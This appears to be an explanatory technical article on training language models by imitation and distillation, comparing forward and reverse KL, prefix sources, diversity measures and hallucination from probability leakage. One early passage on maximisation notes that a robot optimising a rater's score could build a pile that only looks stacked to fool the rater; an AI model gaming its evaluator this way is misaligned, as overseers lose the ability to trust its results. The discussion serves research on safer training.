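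Ke and colleagues suggest considering measures other than f-divergences, including the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose slow success is 1 unit from fast success, and failure is 10. The robot that always fails is then 9.5 units from the person, while the one that succeeds slowly 95% of the time is 0.95 units away. The method depends on sensible distances, which are easy enough to choose for three outcomes but much harder for written answers, where changing one word can make a true sentence false.

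### Maximisation and meeting halfway

Christiano suggests training the robot to maximise an objective instead of copying the person. A developer could infer the person's goal and train the robot to achieve it, or ask a rater to score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either method can score slow stacking above failure.

Maximisation also gives up the main safety advantage of imitation, which is that a perfect copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. A robot that maximises a score has reason to do whatever raises it, and a pile that only looks stacked to the rater would score as well as one that is actually stacked. Christiano calls maximisation a sensible response, and the only one that people really understood when he wrote the post, but he still wants to find ways to avoid its problems.

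Penalising the robot for departing from the person's behaviour would limit such tricks, but it can also bring back the original problem. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, with a reverse-KL penalty of strength τ for departing from the person's distribution. If the person stacks slowly once in a million trials, the robot succeeds more often than it fails only when τ is below about 0.09.

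In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests changing the demonstration. A person and an AI system both attempt the task, and a second AI system, the evaluator, tries to tell which attempt is whose. The first AI system tries to pass for the person. The person always completes the task, but tries to do it in a way that could pass for the AI system's work. In the blocks example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then copy the demonstration exactly.

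*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which human players sometimes collect a star that the AI player can't learn to collect. If the evaluator learns that anyone who collects a star is human, an AI player trained to pass for human may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as a person. The remedy is for the person to stop collecting stars, retrain the evaluator, and repeat until the evaluator can't tell the human and AI players apart.

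This approach works only for tasks that the person and the AI system can do in the same way. Christiano gives the example of a person who can move only by walking and an AI system that can move only by crawling, so neither can demonstrate a movement the other can copy. The procedure also takes a lot of work, because the person has to understand what distinguishes their behavior from the AI system's. Christiano thinks researchers already do something similar informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrating them in ways those systems can copy.

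A language model that lacks a fact is in much the same position as the robot. If its demonstrators all know the fact, they never say "I am not sure", even though that is the right answer for the model. To meet the model halfway, the demonstrators would have to write that sentence wherever the model doesn't know the answer, which they can do only if someone first finds out what the model knows.

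## From single tokens to whole answers

An answer is a sequence of tokens, so training a model to imitate a demonstrator requires choosing both a divergence and the prefixes after which to compare their next-token distributions. Either the demonstrator or the model can write these prefixes. The choice of divergence is easy to confuse with the choice of prefixes, because each direction of KL, applied to whole answers, determines who writes the prefixes.

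### The chain rule

Since token probabilities multiply, the log ratio of p to q for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Write p_t and q_t for the two next-token distributions after the prefix at position t. Averaging the sum over the demonstrator's answers, and then the opposite ratio over the model's answers, gives

KL(p‖q) = Σ E[KL(p_t‖q_t)], with prefixes from the demonstrator

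KL(q‖p) = Σ E[KL(q_t‖p_t)], with prefixes from the model

Both sums run over positions, and E is the average over prefixes.

Suppose every answer has two tokens. The demonstrator starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, while the model starts with each half the time. After A, both have the same distribution over the second token. After B, the demonstrator picks each of two continuations half the time, while the model picks the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

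| Divergence | Whole answers | Token sum, demonstrator's prefixes | Token sum, model's prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.623 |
| Reverse KL | 0.695 | 0.548 | 0.695 |
| JS | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.153 |
| TV | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Forward KL gives the model's error after B a weight of only 10%, because the demonstrator rarely starts with B, while reverse KL gives it a weight of 50%.

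For JS and TV, the sum over tokens does not equal the value for whole answers. In TV, errors at different positions can cancel. In the example, the demonstrator and the model both write B and then the second continuation 5% of the time, although they disagree at both steps. JS compares each whole-answer distribution with an equal mixture of the two, but after B that mixture gives more weight to the model, because the model writes B five times as often. Minimising JS or TV token by token therefore minimises a different quantity from the JS or TV between whole answers.

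### Four combinations

Two of the sums in the table, forward KL on the model's prefixes and reverse KL on the demonstrator's prefixes, don't come from any whole-answer KL. Both can be used as losses when the teacher's probabilities are available. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) matches each combination of KL direction and prefix source to an established kind of training.

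| | Demonstrator's prefixes | Model's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level forward KL | Supervised fine-tuning, or classical distillation | DAgger, with expert advice on the learner's own attempts |
| Token-level reverse KL | Similar to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings | The usual form of on-policy distillation |

They tested all four by distilling Qwen3 teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Across matched comparisons, switching from forward to reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points, and switching from the teacher's prefixes to the student's raised it by 1.80. When they trained on up to 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 128, the order changed. The student's prefixes were then worth 3.55 points and reverse KL 1.21. (The direction of KL had a much larger effect on entropy than the source of the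 prefixes did.)

These comparisons hold the number of training steps fixed, which favours the student's prefixes. The student must write new text throughout training, while a developer can store and reuse the teacher's text and probabilities. In the one setting they checked, reverse KL on 128 tokens, Zhao and colleagues reached higher accuracy with stored teacher text for the same amount of computing.

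### Compounding errors

A model trained only on the demonstrator's prefixes gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

Suppose a robot has to take 100 steps and, while on course, makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step. If an error throws it off course for good, it spends about 4.9 steps off course on average. If it recovers at once, the average is 0.1. The average number of steps off course grows with the square of the task's length in the first case, but only in proportion to the length in the second. DAgger teaches the learner to recover, so it can help only where recovery is possible.

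For many years, the quadratic figure was the standard theoretical argument against behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on the loss. Earlier analyses counted wrong actions step by step. Minimising log loss, the usual cross-entropy, is maximum likelihood estimation over whole demonstrations, so a classical result about maximum likelihood applies. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and expert's distributions over whole demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and the bound doesn't depend on their length. A small distance also limits how much worse the learner can score on any task whose total reward has a fixed range.

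The theorem assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Using separate parameters for each step would reintroduce a factor of the length into the bound. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the number of steps. Small tests on language generation gave mostly similar results, though they were less clear.

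### Long answers from a limited model

Language models don't usually meet the first requirement. Suppose a demonstrator writes 100 A's in a row in 99% of answers and 100 B's in a row in the rest. The model doesn't condition on its prefix, so its only parameter is b, the probability of writing B at each position. With b near zero, it nearly always writes 100 A's, and its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is only 0.005. Maximum likelihood instead sets b to 1%, the overall share of B's, because a tiny b gives an answer of 100 B's an extremely low log-likelihood. Each token now looks almost right, but 63% of the model's answers contain a stray B. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.40, about 80 times the lowest possible value. With answers of 10 tokens, the squared distance is only 11 times the lowest value.

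In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this ratio of the learned model's error to that of the best model available. They prove that under log loss the ratio can grow at least in proportion to the answer's length, even when no model gives any token a probability near zero. Without this restriction, the ratio has no upper limit. Smoothing the loss with the demonstrator's own probabilities and using a form of cross-validation reduces the ratio to roughly the answer's length. No loss that adds up a term for each token can do better in general, even if the demonstrator is queried on the learner's prefixes.

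The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. A more elaborate estimator keeps the ratio constant at any length, but it is impractical because it has to solve a game over the entire set of possible models. For a simple kind of model, a softmax over fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of the length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, efficient algorithms can still reduce the ratio modestly, to the length divided by any constant the developer chooses, but this requires more computation.

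A year later, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measure error by the forward KL between whole answers, which log loss minimises, and assume a limit on how far the model can underrate any token. Then, for answers of any length, the learned model's error is at most slightly more than a constant times the best model's, plus an error from limited data that grows in proportion to length. They prove that the resulting growth in the data needed is unavoidable.

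Both results are correct, and the example with A's and B's shows why they differ. In forward KL, the best available model has b at 1%, so its ratio is exactly 1. In squared Hellinger distance, the best model almost always writes A's, and maximum likelihood training doesn't produce it. KL has an exact chain rule, so log loss can control whole-answer KL one token at a time. Squared Hellinger distance has only a loose version of that rule, in which the sum over tokens can be as large as the whole-answer value times the answer's length.

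Xu and colleagues call the growth with length that Rohatgi and colleagues found an artefact of the metric, and argue that length belongs in the data term because more data can shrink that term. Their argument is convincing when the best available forward KL is small, but in the example it is 5.5 nats for answers of 100 tokens and keeps growing with length. The standard inequality that converts a KL into a limit on lost performance then gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative for a score between 0 and 1. Most answers contain stray B's even at the setting with the lowest KL, so reaching that minimum doesn't help the user.

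### When the expert makes mistakes

On-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when teacher and student have the same architecture, so limited capacity may not explain its advantage. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suggest that the teacher's mistakes explain it instead. In their model, the teacher acts correctly with probability 1−η at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. The goal is for the student to perform as well as the teacher would without the noise.

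Recorded demonstrations are then a very poor source of information about long tasks. With an error rate of 5% and 100 steps, only 0.6% of demonstrations contain no mistake. In the worst case, the learner gets no information about the rest of the task from a demonstration after its first mistake, so the number of demonstrations required grows exponentially with the task's length. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method of learning from recordings alone can avoid this growth. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert for advice while attempting the task itself, the requirement grows only with the square of the length, and under stronger conditions it doesn't grow at all.

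The guarantee for learning on the learner's own prefixes holds with either direction of KL, so the advantage comes from the source of the prefixes. In experiments on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, the on-policy method did about as well as fine-tuning when the expert was clean and much better when it was noisy. The proof assumes that one of the models under consideration matches the clean expert. It also assumes that the expert is as reliable after the learner's mistakes as anywhere else, which is often untrue of a language model.

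### What implementations leave out

Each token affects the reverse KL between whole answers through its own log ratio and by determining which prefixes come next. Suppose a teacher starts with A or B equally often, and the student can copy the teacher perfectly after A but has an unavoidable reverse KL of 1 nat after B. Minimising the whole-answer reverse KL makes the student start with B only 27% of the time, because it can't match the teacher as well after B. Most programs treat the sampled text as fixed, which leaves the student at 50% and removes one of the ways reverse KL concentrates probability.

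Developers accept this because the full gradient is very noisy, since it gives each token credit or blame for every later log ratio in the answer. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case bound on its variance grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square for the shortened version. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement. Song and Zheng describe a method that discounts later tokens gradually. With this method, full credit produced huge gradients and a rapid collapse in entropy, and partial credit worked better than full credit or none. Zucchet and Linderman note that when the student trains on its own text, the shortened update generally isn't the gradient of any fixed loss.

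Many programs also save computing by using the teacher's probability for only the token that the student sampled. Directly differentiating that token's log ratio gives a gradient that averages to zero, so programs use the log ratio as a reward instead, which gives the correct reverse-KL gradient on average. But a single sample gives little information about what the student should have written. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the teacher strongly prefers the third. If the student samples the first and receives a penalty, the update raises the logits of the other two in proportion to the student's probabilities, so the second token's logit rises 399 times as much as the third's.

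Penalties of this kind are normal. When Fu and colleagues began distilling a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model into a Qwen2.5 student of the same size, most sampled tokens had a negative reward. Some penalties arose because the two models split certain markers into tokens differently, which led the teacher to assign low probability to good text. Ignoring the affected tokens raised the student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7.

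A common compromise is to compare the two models on only the k most likely tokens. The program can then either rescale both distributions so that the chosen tokens sum to one, or keep the remaining probability as a single extra category, a tail bucket. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens 0.5 and 0.3, and the student gives them 0.25 and 0.15. After rescaling, both distributions are (0.625, 0.375), so the loss is zero even though the student puts 60% of its probability on other tokens. With a tail bucket, the forward KL is 0.33, and training moves probability back to the top two. However, a tail bucket can't correct how the student divides probability within the tail.

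These details also affect entropy. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, when the student's distribution determined the top k, rescaling kept entropy roughly the same for every k early in training, while a tail bucket raised it as k fell. The pattern reversed when the teacher's distribution determined the top k. The choice of divergence had little influence on either result. Zucchet and Linderman also found the first pattern when they used the student's top k in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which learned chemistry questions from a copy of itself that had access to a correct solution. Two programs that both minimise "reverse KL" can therefore change entropy by different amounts.

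Fu and colleagues use the teacher's top tokens with rescaling. Their student averaged 41.7 on the five benchmarks, one point more than single-token training without the mismatched markers. That one-point gain is hard to interpret, because solving one more problem on either of the two 30-problem AIME tests would raise the average by 0.67. The advantage was larger when the student learned mathematics and a household-task game together (41.7 against 36.6). Song and Zheng also describe methods that compute the top k terms exactly and add a correction whenever the student samples a token from the tail, which recovers the full reverse-KL gradient on average.

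A paper can misstate which direction of KL it used. Zucchet and Linderman found that one 2026 paper on self-distillation reports using reverse KL, but its released code uses forward KL.

### When the prefix has already gone wrong

When a student is trained on its own text, the teacher scores continuations of prefixes it would never have written. Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a 4-billion-parameter student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher could solve the puzzle, and it gave low probability to the phrases that led the student to this mistake. But it did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

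That outcome is harmless if the student learns to avoid the earlier phrases, but repetition is more troublesome. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher, given the same text, also assigns a high probability to the next repeat. The two distributions nearly agree, so every divergence is small and training on any of them doesn't correct the student. The gap between the models' probabilities also becomes more erratic later in long answers. Song and Zheng report a related finding from mathematical reasoning, where a teacher continuing a student's answer succeeds less often when the student's part is longer.

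In other cases, the teacher detects the mistake. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that the teacher's distribution then has two peaks, one for continuing the faulty reasoning and one for a word such as "Wait" that begins a correction. Suppose the teacher gives each option 50%, while the student gives 99.9% to continuing and 0.1% to "Wait". Forward KL is 2.76, nearly all of it due to the student's low probability for "Wait", while reverse KL is 0.69, nearly all of it due to the continuation. Forward KL pushes the logit for "Wait" up with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.007 for reverse KL.

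Forward KL teaches the student to stop partway through a mistake, but it can cause large, unstable updates towards words the student hardly ever uses. Some developers cap the loss per token for this reason. Reverse KL produces smaller, more stable updates, but they mostly change how the student continues the mistake.

Neither direction can show the student a whole correction. When the teacher predicts "Wait", the training text still continues with the word the student wrote. The teacher may predict "Wait" again at the next token and the one after, without ever showing what should follow it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that learning to write "Wait" can be enough to make a capable student correct itself, but the student has to produce the rest of the correction without the teacher's guidance.

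Their remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the student's draft, then train the student on the rewritten version with forward KL. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score on five sets of competition mathematics problems from 33.3 to 37.9. Training on the student's unedited drafts gave 35.8, both with forward KL on the full vocabulary and with reverse KL on the top k tokens. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, training on unedited drafts gave 25.3 with forward KL and 26.2 with reverse KL, while training on rewritten drafts gave 26.9. These results don't isolate the effect of better prefixes, because the teacher also sees the student's complete draft when it supplies the target probabilities.

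## Output diversity: what the experiments show

Researchers measure diversity in several ways, and a training method can look more varied on one measure and less varied on another.

### What the measures count

Token entropy is the average entropy of a model's next-token distributions. Developers can log it in any training run, but it counts mere changes in wording as diversity. Zucchet and Linderman also note that averaging over all tokens gives long answers more weight than averaging each answer separately, and that the two averages can move in opposite directions.

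Other measures compare finished answers. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in the generated text divided by the total number of word pairs, and self-BLEU is the overlap in wording between answers. Random words count as variety under both measures.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Varied wording doesn't raise it, and neither do varied mistakes. A model can also raise pass@k by becoming more accurate without becoming more varied, so it matters how much the score grows with k. Guessing inflates the score on multiple-choice tests. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, but 16 such guesses include a right one 99% of the time.

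Recall is the share of the demonstrator's outputs that the model can also produce. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) contrasts it with entropy, which can be high for random text. A softmax model gives every text some probability, so its recall would always be 100% if any positive probability counted. The usable version compares the model's probabilities with the demonstrator's and lowers the score when the model produces the demonstrator's outputs far too rarely. Estimating it requires samples of the demonstrator's text and a way to judge which texts are similar.

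### KL direction and the source of the text

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with the student's own text, so either could cause low diversity. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a 0.6-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems. For each teacher they trained four students, one for each combination of KL direction and text source.

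Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Students trained on their own text had slightly more entropy than students trained on the teacher's text, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of KL direction. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. The size of the teacher made almost no difference, but the three teachers had nearly the same entropy, so the experiment doesn't show how a higher-entropy teacher would affect the student. Each of the twelve settings was run only once.

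Forward KL seemed to reduce accuracy when the students sampled at full randomness. In a later test with less random sampling, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 42.9% for the untrained base model. Much of the apparent drop in accuracy with forward KL may therefore come from sampling a broader distribution rather than from worse learning.

Zhao and colleagues found that reverse KL improved accuracy, but average accuracy can rise while a model's answers become more alike, so the gain isn't evidence about diversity.

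### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

A teacher may put nearly all its probability on one token at most positions but spread it over several at a few, such as where a solution could proceed in different ways. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that students distilled with reverse KL lose variety mainly at these positions. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled with reverse KL.

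The method uses reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL on the roughly 15–20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The forward KL covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student doesn't have to match the tail of the teacher's distribution. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@8 rose by 1.4 points for the student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for the one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for the one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points respectively.

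For the two larger students, pass@8 rose clearly more than average accuracy, which suggests that their answers became more varied as well as better. But some of the benchmarks are very small, and seven extra problems on the three smallest account for 3.5 points of the largest student's 5.1-point gain.

Jin and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two directions. The table averages their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student over the four benchmarks they used for every version.

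| Training loss | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL only | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL only | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Reverse KL and an entropy bonus | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL, and forward KL on a random 20% of tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL, and forward KL on all tokens | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL, and forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 31.7 | 50.7 |

One AIME problem changes these pass@8 averages by 0.8 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Forward KL alone did no better on pass@8 than reverse KL alone, even though theory and the entropy experiments suggest it should produce more variety. Adding forward KL to reverse KL did help, and applying it to all tokens worked as well for pass@8 as applying it only to selected ones, though selecting tokens mattered more for average accuracy.

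The entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as the selective method did, but left the student further from the teacher's distribution where the teacher was uncertain. A model can gain entropy by giving probability to tokens the teacher would be unlikely to produce, which adds little useful variety. The comparison is confounded because the reverse-KL part of the loss scores only the token that the student sampled, while the forward-KL part uses up to 16 of the teacher's probabilities. Adding forward KL therefore gives the student more information at each position as well as a different penalty.

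Luong and colleagues modified reverse KL to remove its tendency to make students overconfident. They trained every student on the same fixed text, so the source of the text could not explain differences between the losses. Distinct-2 was 0.755 under forward KL, 0.600 under ordinary reverse KL and 0.622 under the new loss. The ranking was different on Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between outputs: 0.35 under forward KL, 0.34 under reverse KL and 0.325 under the new loss. By that measure, reverse KL had not reduced variety. The new loss also improved quality. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student averaged 23.1 on ROUGE-L with it, compared with 21.1 under reverse KL and 20.9 under forward KL.

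### When the teacher is a copy of the student

In one common form of self-distillation, the student writes several answers and a program picks a correct one. A copy of the student is given that answer and acts as the teacher, scoring the student's answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville argue in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) that this method favours the kind of solution the student already writes most often.

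Suppose a student model solves a problem by method X two-thirds of the time and by method Y the rest, and both methods always work. The teacher is the same model, but it is given a solution first. It uses X 90% of the time when given a solution by X, and 20% of the time when given one by Y. Having a solution makes the teacher less diverse than the student, with an average entropy of 0.38 nats compared with 0.64.

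Two-thirds of the sampled solutions use X. The teacher gives X a probability of 0.9 when shown one of these solutions and 0.2 when shown one of the others. The student isn't shown the solution, so it has to learn a single probability for both cases. Minimising forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities (⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.2), which leaves X at 67%. Minimising reverse KL averages the log-odds, which raises X to 73%. The next solutions are sampled from the updated student, so more of them use X and its share can rise again.

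Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove a general result for reverse KL, with an optional penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best student gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y) exp(A(y)/(1+β))

where p₀ is the starting model and A(y) is the average increase in the log probability of y when the teacher sees a correct solution. If answers by the more common method have a higher A, their lead grows. Reinforcement learning that gives X and Y the same reward has no such effect on the best model, which would keep X at twice the probability of Y. The proof holds the teacher fixed, whereas in their experiments the teacher slowly follows the student.

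The researchers tested the prediction on a path-finding task. Each route through a graph passes through words of one category, such as birds or fruits, and the training graphs have both short and long routes to a target. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by self-distillation did well on its first attempt but gained little from further attempts. Its answers covered fewer categories than those of models trained by reinforcement learning. It also failed on graphs where a missing edge blocked some of the correct routes. When the researchers showed the teacher increasingly varied sets of solutions from other models, the students' answers remained about equally narrow.

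One experiment compared self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, on multiple-choice science questions. The figures below are averages over four sciences and three runs.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
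| Olmo 3 7B | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better single answers than GRPO but gained less from repeated attempts. Some of GRPO's advantage at 16 attempts may come from inconsistent guessing, though guessing correctly is much harder on the path-finding task. Token entropy was misleading as a measure of diversity on the science questions, where it was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO.

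These experiments compare self-distillation with reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman varied the divergence while training Olmo 3 7B by self-distillation on the chemistry questions. Entropy fell steadily as they moved from forward KL towards reverse KL, and collapsed under reverse KL. In self-distillation, a student with less diverse outputs produces a teacher with less diverse outputs, which reduces the student's diversity further.

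The default settings, which use JS and a slow-moving teacher, prevented this collapse. Even with JS, entropy collapsed when the teacher was always an exact copy of the current student. Moving the teacher only 5% of the way towards the student at each update avoided the collapse and worked much like never updating the teacher. As long as entropy didn't collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings.

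In similar experiments on school mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the divergence affected how high the learning rate could be before training made the student worse. Reverse KL made the student worse than its starting model at a rate of 0.00001, while divergences closer to forward KL still improved it at three times that rate.

Keeping token entropy high doesn't necessarily preserve different solutions. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' science experiments, entropy stayed high, but the pass@16 scores in the table were low. They write their loss as reverse KL, but these experiments follow the configuration of an earlier method whose default divergence, according to Zucchet and Linderman, is JS. If they kept that default, the low scores are for JS rather than reverse KL.

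### Changing the loss or raising the temperature

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts and answers with cross-entropy and with GEM, the method whose solution matches reverse KL with an entropy bonus. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5 with GEM and 75.5 with cross-entropy, while single answers were about equally good (32.6 and 32.7). GEM needed about half as many samples to match cross-entropy's results. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the model's inputs, raised pass@100 to only 76.6 and 75.6.

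GEM also did better in chat, where its win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than cross-entropy's when a separate model picked the best of 32 answers. It preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge too. The model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points after fine-tuning with GEM, compared with 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

Developers can also get more varied text from an existing model by raising its sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. GEM is closely related to temperature sampling because it fits a sharpened copy of the model by cross-entropy. If both methods reach the same optimum, a GEM model with β = 0.7 gives the same probabilities as a cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about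 1.4. Raising the temperature may therefore provide some of GEM's gain without GEM training. But fine-tuning lasted only three passes over the data, so the two models may have been far from that optimum.

Raising the temperature makes unacceptable tokens more likely, and entropy can't distinguish this from useful diversity. Suppose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are acceptable next, and a model gives them 99% of its probability and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 49,980. At a temperature of 1.2, the unacceptable tokens get 7% of the probability, and at 1.5 they get 39%. Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one of them. If every position were like this one, 37% of 100-token texts would contain no unacceptable tokens at a temperature of 1, but only about one in 2,000 would at 1.2.

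Verine and colleagues analyse a model with two faults. At one position it favours some acceptable tokens over others, and at another it gives some probability to unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature makes the choice among acceptable tokens more even, but it also makes unacceptable tokens more likely. Recall typically rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Precision, the share of the model's text that the demonstrator could plausibly have written, falls as the temperature rises. A model trained by forward KL is vulnerable to this increase in unacceptable tokens because it tends to leave some probability on tokens its demonstrator never uses.

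Verine and colleagues show that three existing losses, including TaiLr, favour precision because they give less weight to text to which the model assigns low probability. They modify these losses to favour recall. In most of their experiments the modified losses raised recall, and some of the resulting models offered better trade-offs between precision and recall across temperatures than models trained in the ordinary way. They recommend training for recall and then lowering the temperature to regain precision. Temperature can only reshape the distribution a model has learned, whereas a different loss can change which outputs the model learns to treat as plausible.

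### Narrow data and narrow rewards

Models may also lack diversity because they are trained on narrow data or narrow rewards, whatever the divergence. Narrow data explain much of the entropy lost in fine-tuning, since OLMo 2's entropy matched its loss on the fine-tuning answers. But data alone can't explain why GEM and cross-entropy produced different amounts of variety from the same answers, or why forward and reverse KL moved entropy in opposite directions in Zucchet and Linderman's distillation experiment, even when the teacher and its text were the same.

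There is a stronger case that rewards narrow a model's output, because a reward combined with a KL penalty can define a target distribution that is itself narrow. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that this effect is extreme at common settings. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target under a reverse-KL penalty of strength τ = 0.001 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When a rare answer and a common one earn the same reward, weakening the penalty doesn't make the rare one relatively more likely, and neither does switching to a forward-KL penalty.

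GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for writing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model already preferred. The target can't fully explain this result, because equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio of 1s to 2s, and nothing in the target favours 2. So the training process must have narrowed the model further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes it.

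GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the reward with a method called MARA, which adds a bonus for good answers that the reference model rarely writes. With this bonus, the optimal model gives the same probability to every answer above a chosen quality threshold. In many runs, the model then learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often. MARA increased variety with either direction of the KL penalty, but changing the direction alone didn't solve the problem.

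Results on creative prompts were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each prompt. The average was 4.0 both before training and after GRPO, 4.1 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, and 4.6 with MARA and a forward-KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so this is at most weak evidence of an advantage for the forward penalty. A measure of diversity based on differences in meaning fell from 0.22 before training to about 0.19 under all methods.

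## Hallucination: invented content and confident guesses

A model trained by imitation can learn to write falsehoods in two ways. It can put probability on text that its demonstrator would never produce, or it can copy the demonstrator's confident way of stating facts without having learned the facts. The choice of divergence directly affects the first problem, but its effect on factual knowledge is more complicated.

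### Leakage over a long answer

If a model gives 0.1% of its probability at every position to tokens the demonstrator would never use there, its chance of avoiding all of them for 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. About 63% of answers of that length would therefore contain at least one. But this misplaced probability adds only 0.001 nats per token to the forward KL, so removing it would barely lower the loss. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 0.1% over 200 tokens, where the chance of at least one such token is 18%, to explain how a model with a very good loss can still write poor text.

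A stray token may be only a misspelling, but it also becomes part of the prefix for everything that follows. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) illustrates this with a simple model that counts which word follows each run of four words, then mixes in a little uniform noise so that no word has zero probability. Once the model samples a word that its counts rule out, the new run of words does not appear in the training data, so the model samples the next word from the noise alone. Neural networks handle unfamiliar prefixes better, but a wrong name near the start of an answer still affects the rest.

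Reverse KL penalises leakage more heavily than forward KL. If a teacher gives the stray tokens a total probability of one in a billion and the student gives them 0.1%, the reverse KL is 0.013 nats per token, about 13 times the forward KL. Developers can't compute reverse KL against human text, so they usually exclude the least likely tokens when the model generates text. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

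Meister and colleagues tested five adjustments of this kind, including lower temperatures, on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. They used the larger GPT-J as a stand-in for the demonstrator. Stronger adjustments generally produced tokens to which GPT-J assigned higher probability, but also excluded more of the tokens that GPT-J might have generated. Text quality, as measured by MAUVE, was best at intermediate settings.

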